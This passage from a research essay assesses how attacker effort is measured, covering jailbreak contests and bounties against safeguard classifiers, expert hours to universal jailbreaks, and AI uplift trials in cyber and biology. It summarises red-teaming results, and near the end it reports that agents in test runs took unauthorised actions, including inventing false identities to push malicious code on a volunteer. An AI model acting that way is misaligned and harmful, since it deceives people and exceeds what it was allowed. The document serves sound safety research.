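Success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the successor contest, participants could try out an attack before submitting it for judging. Their 8,648 successes made up 3.2 per cent of the attacks they tried but 12.8 per cent of those they submitted. The number of scenarios that anyone solved is more useful for establishing whether a successful attack exists. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

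The organisers also have a better record of effort than most public challenges, because every attack has to pass through their website. They gave each participant a different set of false names for the models so that nobody could pick a target by reputation, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. The organisers can't tell from the logs how skilled those people were or how long they spent thinking between attempts.

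A few participants mattered far more than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. Four of the families each came from a single person. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If those four people had not taken part, the organisers might have concluded that attacks were much harder to reuse.

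Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. This is weak evidence of how long one person would need for a first success, because participants could reuse an attack that had already worked. The success rate against some models increased, perhaps when someone found a better attack and used it repeatedly.

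### Bounty hunters and the public

Anthropic has tested a defence called constitutional classifiers with both invited participants and the public. These are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block anything that could help someone make, for example, a chemical or biological weapon.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 800 people applied to attack a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, how much time they had and whether they had shown ethical judgement. The invitees included university professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

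The participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and told participants how the defence was built. It also told them which of their answers had passed, which a real attacker often couldn't judge.

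The researchers estimated effort from the times at which people used the system, then adjusted it using a survey of participants' own estimates. The total was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, or about 26 hours per active participant. Anthropic paid $95,000, roughly $20 an hour, so the programme probably depended on people who enjoyed the challenge or hoped for a big prize.

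Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, but the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading instead of getting around the defence. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The paper reports such partial successes, but a headline count of universal jailbreaks omits them.

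The prototype's more serious limitation was that it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A model that refused everything would be perfectly safe, so a result like this means little unless readers also know how much legitimate use the defence blocks.

Anthropic then let anyone attack a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model. The prizes were $10,000 for the first person to get the model to answer all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

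The public succeeded in a week and selected experts failed in two months, but the public had two fewer questions to solve and probably faced a more permissive defence. In announcing the demonstration, The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, described a version that wrongly refused only an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same version and questions to find out what an open call adds.

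Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used further bounties to compare four later versions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions in enough detail:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
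| Checks answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The earlier design, now usable in practice, no longer withstood every attack. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it, which by their own estimates took an average of 27 hours each. They found none for the final version, which Cunningham and colleagues call the most robust of the four versions.

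The numbers are too small to be sure that the final version is harder to break than the earlier design. If the two were equally easy to break, we would expect 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and there would be a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The bounty rules and questions also changed between versions.

Cunningham and colleagues give a discovery time of 30 hours for the one high-risk attack on the final version, but this counts only the hours of the person who succeeded. Everyone together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, so the best estimate of the rate is one such attack per 1,736 hours. With a single success, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours, even if we assume a constant rate.

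According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. For that version, the paper says only that no bounty participant had found a single method that got all the questions answered as fully as an unprotected model would. A company that had relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated its defence.

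### How attacking a model differs from attacking software

Testers can attack a model without understanding how it works inside. Contest participants typed into a web page, did not know which model they were attacking, and saw its response within moments. A newcomer can therefore start on the first day, whereas the students at Ghent needed a 12-week course before they could attack even short protected programs.

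A tester who gets an answer may not be able to tell whether it is any good. Someone who cracks a game can check the crack by playing the game, but only a specialist can check instructions for a dangerous experiment. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another.

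Once somebody has found a jailbreak, others can copy it, as players can download a cracked game. A copied jailbreak is less dependable than a cracked game, because a model may respond differently to the same message each time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

Some copied attacks also work on other companies' models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models in the contest. But none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers who practise on an easy model may therefore collect hundreds of attacks that don't work on the model they care about.

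Unlike most game companies, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see the attacks and change the defence for all users at once. This helps the developer, but test results may be out of date within a few months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much more like protected software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that people can remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any additional filters with few resources, and that the developer cannot fix copies that others already have.

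### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

The institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. The times in the table come from the institute's report, from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of its researchers, and from an article in The Decoder about its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

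| Model | Kind of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Unnamed model in the talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Same model in the talk | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The first two rows are the basis for the institute's finding that one model took about 40 times as much effort to break as another. If each figure comes from a single search, the ratio is very uncertain. Even if the chance of success per hour were constant, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 1,600. The experts' methods are better evidence of progress, because they could use an already public weakness against the earlier model but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

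The talk also shows why an overall figure for a model would be misleading. Developers have put much more work into blocking requests about biological weapons than into most other safeguards, so the same model can take five hours to break on one topic and ten minutes on another. A more capable model is also not necessarily safer. In data from the 2025 agent contest, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's scores on a science test and how well it resisted attack.

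These hours come from attackers with very unusual access. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI says it gave the institute's team unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off certain defences so that the testers could examine others separately. An outsider with the same skills would probably need much longer.

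A safeguard that took seven hours of expert time to break could fail within seven hours of release or last longer. A popular model has far more would-be attackers than the institute has staff, and the fastest of them matters most if others can copy the result. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack, but a novice who waits for someone to publish one may need only a few minutes.

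The time experts need to find a jailbreak is more useful for comparing models, as long as the same team attacks them with the same access and the same kinds of request. Even then, the team gains experience, and if that has made it better at finding jailbreaks, a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards have improved.

The figure can also go out of date before the public sees it. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI made several changes, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking whether the final version was any better. According to Penligent, a security company, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. Penligent cites OpenAI's system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. OpenAI fixed the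 attacks it knew about, but the institute expected to find similar ones if it continued. Developers could give more useful information by reporting how long testers took to find the next jailbreak after each fix.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the UK institute, bug bounty participants, Anthropic's staff and other outside groups all attacked the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Soon after Fable 5 came out in June, someone claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek.

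Part of the difficulty in settling such disputes is that people disagree about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for cyberattacks that considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill they need to turn it into a working attack
- how easily they can get hold of the method

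The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak mostly measures how available it is to attackers, and only until the method becomes public. A jailbreak that took specialists months to find scores zero for availability while they keep it confidential and gets the full score once it is posted online, even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone comparing two safeguards would therefore want to know what the testers could do after breaking each one, as well as how long it took them.

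### People and automated attacks

Developers increasingly use AI models to search for jailbreaks, because models can make many more attempts than people can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, compared automated attacks with a contest for human attackers involving ten models and five defences. The seven best participants shared $14,600. Each task also carried a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one.

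That rule gave people a reason to continue after somebody else had succeeded, but they then spent some of their effort shortening their attacks. Automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal, while people's attacks counted only if the agent also completed the user's ordinary task. Comparing success rates directly would therefore make people look less effective than they were.

Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that attackers who adapt can easily get past some defences for which no successful attacks had been reported. This is a problem for any test that uses a fixed list of old attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair to both models, but the remaining 8.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often someone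 who studied Astra's defences would succeed. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company look for new jailbreaks.

Researchers who want to know whether a defence holds can combine human experts with automated attacks. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence against hidden instructions using seven expert red-teamers from a specialist company. They worked for 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. In one set of banking tasks, the researchers pooled the experts' attacks with those from two automated methods, tried them all on six models, and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked. This measures the worst case better than either group's average success rate would, though it still covers only the attacks that the experts and automated methods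 found.

Hours are a poor measure of an attacker's effort once software does some of the work, because an expert can leave a program running overnight. The research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the amount an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks varies more than hundredfold across four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is only a lower limit, like the time recorded for an attempt that ended without success. At the rate in *Render Before Reading*, $14,000 would pay seven experts for about two days.

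### Who the testers are and what they look for

Testers can find weaknesses only in what they think to test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research suggesting that most red-teamers employed by companies know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. Such a team might try hundreds of ways to obtain malicious code but never notice that the model gives dangerous legal advice or refuses less reliably in another language.

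There is little information on who does this work, known as red-teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people involved in it: six from technology companies, five university researchers, two from independent red-teaming companies and two who worked on government projects. Twelve dealt mainly with models that produce text. The interviewers found them through social media and personal recommendations, so they may not be typical of red-teamers. Still, they hardly resemble the criminals, fraudsters or extremists whom red-teamers are supposed to represent.

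Testers' working conditions may matter too. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teaming with data labelling and content moderation, which companies often give to people without secure jobs. It also argues that companies are setting up red teams in a hurry because they have strong financial, reputational and regulatory reasons to make their products safe. A contractor who wants more work may be reluctant to spend a week on a problem the client did not ask about. Contest participants can ignore the client, but they have to work on the problems that could win them prizes.

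The instructions given to attackers can affect their success almost as much as the choice of target model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues adapted instructions from five real exercises and had an AI attacker use them against five models. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The attacker succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not.

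The instructions in these exercises also differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. People might also respond to instructions differently than an AI model does. But if two companies publish attack success rates without the instructions they gave testers, readers cannot tell whether one model is safer or its testers had worse guidance.

Testers chosen for their skill at jailbreaking may lack other skills that the task needs. In a test of safeguards against biological weapons, for example, an expert jailbreaker can get the model to answer but needs a biologist to recognise which answers would be dangerous. The UK institute's team for the OpenAI tests included both kinds of expertise.

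## Attackers with AI help, and AI agents as attackers

A jailbreak is dangerous only if the model's answers help the person who gets them. Researchers measure this help in an uplift trial. They randomly assign participants to use either an AI model or only ordinary resources such as internet search. Both groups attempt a task that represents part of an attack, and the uplift is the difference between their results.

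A trial with novices tests whether AI turns people who could not attack before into attackers, while a trial with experts tests whether it makes already dangerous people more dangerous. Which group gains more depends on how researchers express the gain. If AI raises novices' success rate from 1 to 4 per cent and experts' from 50 to 65 per cent, novices gain more in relative terms (a factor of 4 against 1.3), but experts gain more in absolute terms (15 percentage points against 3).

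### Trials lasting a few hours

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early hacking study that Meta ran on 62 of its own employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half were novices who had technical backgrounds but did not work in security. They spent an hour on one hacking challenge without AI and then an hour on a similar challenge with Meta's model Llama 3 405B. No novice finished a whole challenge. With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases of the attack and experts 6 per cent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

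Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the study could not separate its effect from that of practice. Ceccato and colleagues had avoided this problem in the car-game experiments. Wan and colleagues also mention that some sessions overlapped with participants' meetings, which would have made the model look worse.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for studying reverse engineering. In random order, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two compiled programs of just over 400 lines each, one with AI help and one without. They took about 70 minutes per program, then explained in writing how to get at a secret file, and earned points for each part of the program they had understood.

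AI help raised the novices' average from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of 98 per cent before rounding, but made no significant difference to the experts. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives their average, apparently also without AI, as 0.06. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and the experts, and conclude from this that the novices matched the experts. But with 24 people in each group, they could easily have missed a substantial difference.

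Experts may have gained little because wrong answers from the AI wasted their time. The researchers' summary of the study, EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), reports that participants followed false leads from the AI in about 20 per cent of sessions, for instance by looking for a weakness that did not exist. When this happened, they took up to twice as long, and experts were among the worst affected. Most participants probably used the default model, GPT-4o, which is now very old.

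In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), experts seemed to gain more from AI help than students did. The study gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The typical participant needed about three of the five hours allowed, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

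The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from the model rather than their expertise. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had expected, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

### Trials lasting a day or more

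*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger cyber trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants had eight hours to try to complete three chains of attack steps, and half of the participants had chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to help them.

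AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with more technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, and the estimates were generally not significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, so AI may have helped mainly by getting them started or motivating them to continue.

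Aguirre and colleagues also report that, among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures leave out everyone who failed, so they are unreliable, like any average of successful attacks alone. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on. That is the right measure for an attacker who can't get around the safeguards, but it is too low for one who can.

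Novices gained far more from AI in a trial of computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had answered questions from four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI outscored them on three of the four.

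This does not make the novices as good as experts, who can use AI too. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only 10 novices answered the written questions, though each answered many. Another 47 people did the programming tasks, usually one each.

In the longest trial, which took eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The organisers, Active Site, gave them five tasks that model the steps of making a virus, but no instructions. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

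The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

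Partial results were more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others succeeded. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average within the trial period. The difference in success rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.059), even in a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one.

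These two biology trials both tested novices with similar models from mid-2025, yet one found a fourfold gain and the other found no clear gain in finishing. Length alone probably does not explain the difference. On a computer, participants can often hand in the model's answer, but in the laboratory they have to carry it out and notice when something is going wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource.

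Attacks on software lie between these two cases. The work happens on a computer, but a long attack has many steps, and a wrong answer early on can waste the rest of the day. Designers should therefore be careful when using a short test of AI help to predict its effect on a whole attack.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps people with security tasks. The biggest gain for skilled people was at NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without, while less skilled teams did worse with it.

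| Study | Time | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 hour per challenge | 22% more phases (not significant) | 6% fewer phases (not significant) |
| Basque and colleagues | About 70 minutes per program | 98% more points per minute | No significant change |
| RAND, easiest chain | Up to 8 hours | 18 points more finished | 5 points more finished |
| NeuroGrid | 3 days | Weaker results | Up to 4.1 times as many tasks |

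Teams in the NeuroGrid contest chose whether to use AI, rather than being assigned to use it or not as they would be in a trial. 120 teams used it and 958 did not, so the elite teams that used it may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. The AI-assisted teams also used agents, whereas participants in the other studies mostly asked a model for advice. Someone who knows how to divide an attack into parts may get much more from an agent than someone who doesn't.

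RAND's figures are weak evidence that novices gain more, because the difference between 18 and 5 points is even less certain than either number. Confirming it, like any interaction between skill and treatment, would take far more participants. Larger gains for novices also wouldn't show that AI mainly increases the threat from novices, because an expert who saves a few hours on a successful attack may do more damage than a novice who gets twice as far and then fails.

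### The same challenges with AI agents

In a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to the agent Claude Code instead of human participants, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved. Model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no security knowledge, and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

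The original trial measured how well people worked with chatbots in late 2025, so it could not predict what an attacker could do a few months later by handing the whole task to an AI. Sperisen and colleagues changed both the models and the way of using them, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from each. Their result still matters more than the original trial's for judging how dangerous novices are.

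An earlier sign of this came from the computer-based biology trial, where models working alone often did better than novices who used them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best out of the models. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to keep cells alive, even though everyone had four hours of training in using it. The result of an uplift trial thus depends on how well participants use AI, and that skill is changing quickly because people are getting more practice and newer systems need less guidance.

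The RAND challenges are also now too easy for comparing models. Almost nobody in the first study could solve the harder ones, and the agent in the second study solved them all, so neither result shows how much difference AI makes on those challenges. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and stop an attack.

### How the choice of people changes the AI's rank

Researchers who compare an AI system with people need a human baseline, the human performance against which they judge the AI. If the participants are unsuitable stand-ins for real attackers, they distort the AI's apparent ability, rather than the apparent strength of a defence as in other security experiments.

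The research organisation METR found that contractors new to a codebase took several times as long to fix problems in it as its maintainers did, although both groups were competent programmers. An AI agent that took as long as the contractors would look as capable as a professional if compared with them, but very slow if compared with the maintainers.

The UK AI Security Institute tracks AI progress in cyberattacks by estimating models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete reliably, measured by how long human experts need for them. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded that trend.

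Suppose the institute had timed people who were five times slower. Every horizon would then be five times as long. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, this is equivalent to

4.7 × log₂(5) ≈ 11 months

of progress. The doubling time itself would stay the same as long as the slower people were five times slower on every task. A trend is therefore less sensitive to the choice of people than a statement such as "the model can do eight hours of expert work".

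Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison in a live network, reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. They also tested several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models. They scored each person and agent on the weaknesses found in roughly ten hours, giving more points for serious or technically difficult ones.

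The better version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models, came second with 95.2 points. The version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2, and OpenAI's agent Codex, also with GPT-5, scored 38.6. Their ranks would have been quite different if the researchers had happened to recruit only the five best or the five weakest of the ten professionals:

| Each agent ranked against | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | Codex |
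|---|---|---|---|
| All ten professionals | 2nd of 11 | 6th of 11 | 9th of 11 |
| The five best | 2nd of 6 | 6th of 6 | 6th of 6 |
| The five weakest | 1st of 6 | 1st of 6 | 4th of 6 |

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS could have ranked first or last with the same findings. The better version came second, and it would have won without one participant, who had studied the university's systems extensively before the test began.

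The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, but by number of valid findings it comes third, with 9, behind two people who had 13 each. It cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues cite for some versions of ARTEMIS was the cost of the GPT-5 version.

The ten-hour period may also have favoured the agents, because people had much less time than in a normal penetration test to use what they learned about the network. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The agents used models from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

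*Humans vs. Machines* shows the same effect in reverse engineering. The researchers gave nine models the two programs from the study by Basque and colleagues and compared them with the 48 people who had already attempted them. They ranked the people by points per minute, but then compared them with the models on points alone, with a maximum of seven:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
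| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |

On the second program, Gemma, a fairly small open-weight model, did about as well as the middle group, far better than the weakest people and far worse than the best. A researcher who had recruited only beginners could have reported that Gemma easily beat humans.

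The researchers tested whether they could rule out a model being more than one point worse than the best people, rather than treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that the two matched. They could rule this out for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. These three models needed about 11 minutes per program, while the best people averaged 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second.

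However, the human baseline of the ten best people on each program probably includes some who had AI help, because each of the 48 people used AI on one of the two programs. The scoring may also have given AI models a small advantage. Points came from written explanations, and a person could lose one for not bothering to name a familiar algorithm, while AI models tend to write everything down.

### Whether stand-in attackers should be allowed to use AI

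Real attackers already use AI, and Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity. If researchers forbid participants to use AI, they measure how well a defence holds up against a kind of attacker who is becoming rare, and they could choose the wrong defence. For example, identifier renaming was a serious obstacle for students, but a model can now suggest new names for a whole program in minutes.

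A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. Active Site blocked AI services on its laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the group without AI still reported using it occasionally. Students who take part from home would have many more opportunities to use it.

The best argument for a ban is that researchers don't control how much help AI gives participants. Companies replace models every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the laboratory trial, so participants who had started with older models could then use a better one. Whether a model refuses a request also depends on how the participant phrases it. If one group gets more help than the other by chance, researchers might mistake the difference for an effect of the defence. And nobody can repeat the experiment once the company has withdrawn the model.

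AI narrowed the gap between novices and experts in the study by Basque and colleagues, but the study deliberately left out obfuscation. It therefore doesn't show that AI makes students better substitutes for professionals in experiments on software protection. Two groups who understand ordinary programs equally fast may still react differently to a protection, especially if only one of them notices when the AI has misread the code.

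When there are enough participants, the best solution is to vary both the protection and access to AI. Suppose the average attack takes:

| | Unprotected | Protected | Protected divided by unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3 |
| With AI | 1 hour | 1.2 hours | 1.2 |

The protection triples the time an attack takes without AI but adds only 12 minutes when attackers use AI. A study that banned AI would have led researchers to recommend a protection that barely slows most current attackers.

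With only 30 or 40 participants, researchers can't measure all four combinations precisely. If they want to predict what will happen to a product, they should usually allow AI. Banning it makes more sense if they want to understand how people read obfuscated code, or to compare their results with older experiments.

Researchers who allow AI should give all participants the same version of the same model and save the conversations. An open-weight model is a good choice because it won't change during the study, although it may be weaker than the best commercial models. Researchers should also let participants practise with the model on a different program first, because otherwise the experiment partly tests who already knew how to use it.

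### Whether AI agents can replace students

If agents can do the whole attack, researchers may question whether they need students. An agent costs little to run, keeps a complete record and can start again with no memory of its last attempt. The same agent can therefore attack both the protected and unprotected versions of a program, which a person can't do without carrying over what they learned from the first. Researchers also don't need to balance groups by skill or wait for next year's course.

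An AI agent gives better evidence than a stand-in when the claim is only that an attack is possible. A pirate can use the same agent as the researcher, so if it breaks a protection in an hour for a few dollars, the company has direct evidence that people with little skill can break it too. The agent doesn't need to resemble a human attacker for this to hold.

Comparing two defences is more difficult, because agents do not read programs as people do. In *Humans vs. Machines*, people followed the structure of the code and kept returning to parts they had already seen, while the successful agents fetched code from all over the program and rarely went back. A protection that tires people out by making them reread the same code might hardly slow such an agent. One that makes the program very long could hinder an agent more than a person, since a model can only take in a limited amount of text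 at once.

An agent's result also depends on its tools. Gemma's score on the first program rose from 3.2 to 6.8 when the researchers gave it the entire decompiled code instead of making it request each part. On the second program, GPT-5.5 Pro did worse when given the complete output of one decompiler than when it requested code through its tools. A protection that seems to stop an agent may therefore only interfere with how one set of tools presents the code, and an attacker could get past it by changing tools.

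*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested language models on programs obfuscated before, during and after compilation. Models that reason step by step could cope with severe obfuscation, and reasoning ability mattered more than model size. Such models are therefore plausible attackers, but no people attacked the same programs, so the study does not show that obfuscation that is hard for a model is also hard for a person.

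Defenders can deliberately use measures that affect AI models but not people. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) is about attacks meant to confuse models that help with reverse engineering. For example, a program might contain text that misleads a model but would be ignored by a person. Researchers who tested such a defence only on agents would overestimate how well it works against people, while those who tested it only on students without AI might conclude that it does nothing.

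It is also easy to overestimate how much evidence a large number of runs provides. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person attacking a hundred times than like a hundred people. Suppose a defence's effect varies between models with a standard deviation of b, and between runs of the same model with a standard deviation of w. With m models and n runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is

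√(b²/m + w²/(mn)).

If the standard deviation is 0.5 both between models and between runs of the same model, three models with 100 runs each give a standard error of 0.29, while ten models with five runs each give 0.17. The second design is more precise with a sixth of the runs. But many models are trained on similar data, so even ten of them may not be ten independent attackers.

Agents can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. In Lin and colleagues' university test, two of the existing agents refused the task and scored nothing, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without refusals. ARTEMIS missed a serious weakness that 80 per cent of the professionals found, because exploiting it required clicking through a graphical interface. However, it broke into an old server that people had given up on when their browsers would not load the page. Researchers should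 therefore read the record of a failed run before counting that run as a success for the defence.

An AI agent may break rules that a student who signed a consent form would probably follow. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. These agents had open internet access, which most experiments on software protection do not need, so researchers can usually run the agent on an isolated machine. Lin and colleagues could not isolate their agents from a live network, and someone had to watch them the whole time, which reduced the labour saved.

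Nobody seems to have tested whether protections would rank in the same order against agents as against students. Research groups that have already run student experiments could find out with fairly little effort by giving agents the same protected and unprotected programs, tasks and tools, and comparing the effect of each protection. They should use programs that have never been public, because a model's training data may include the solution to a published challenge. If the rankings agree across several kinds of protection, agents could replace students in the early rounds of testing, when a developer has 20 variants to compare and would never find enough students.
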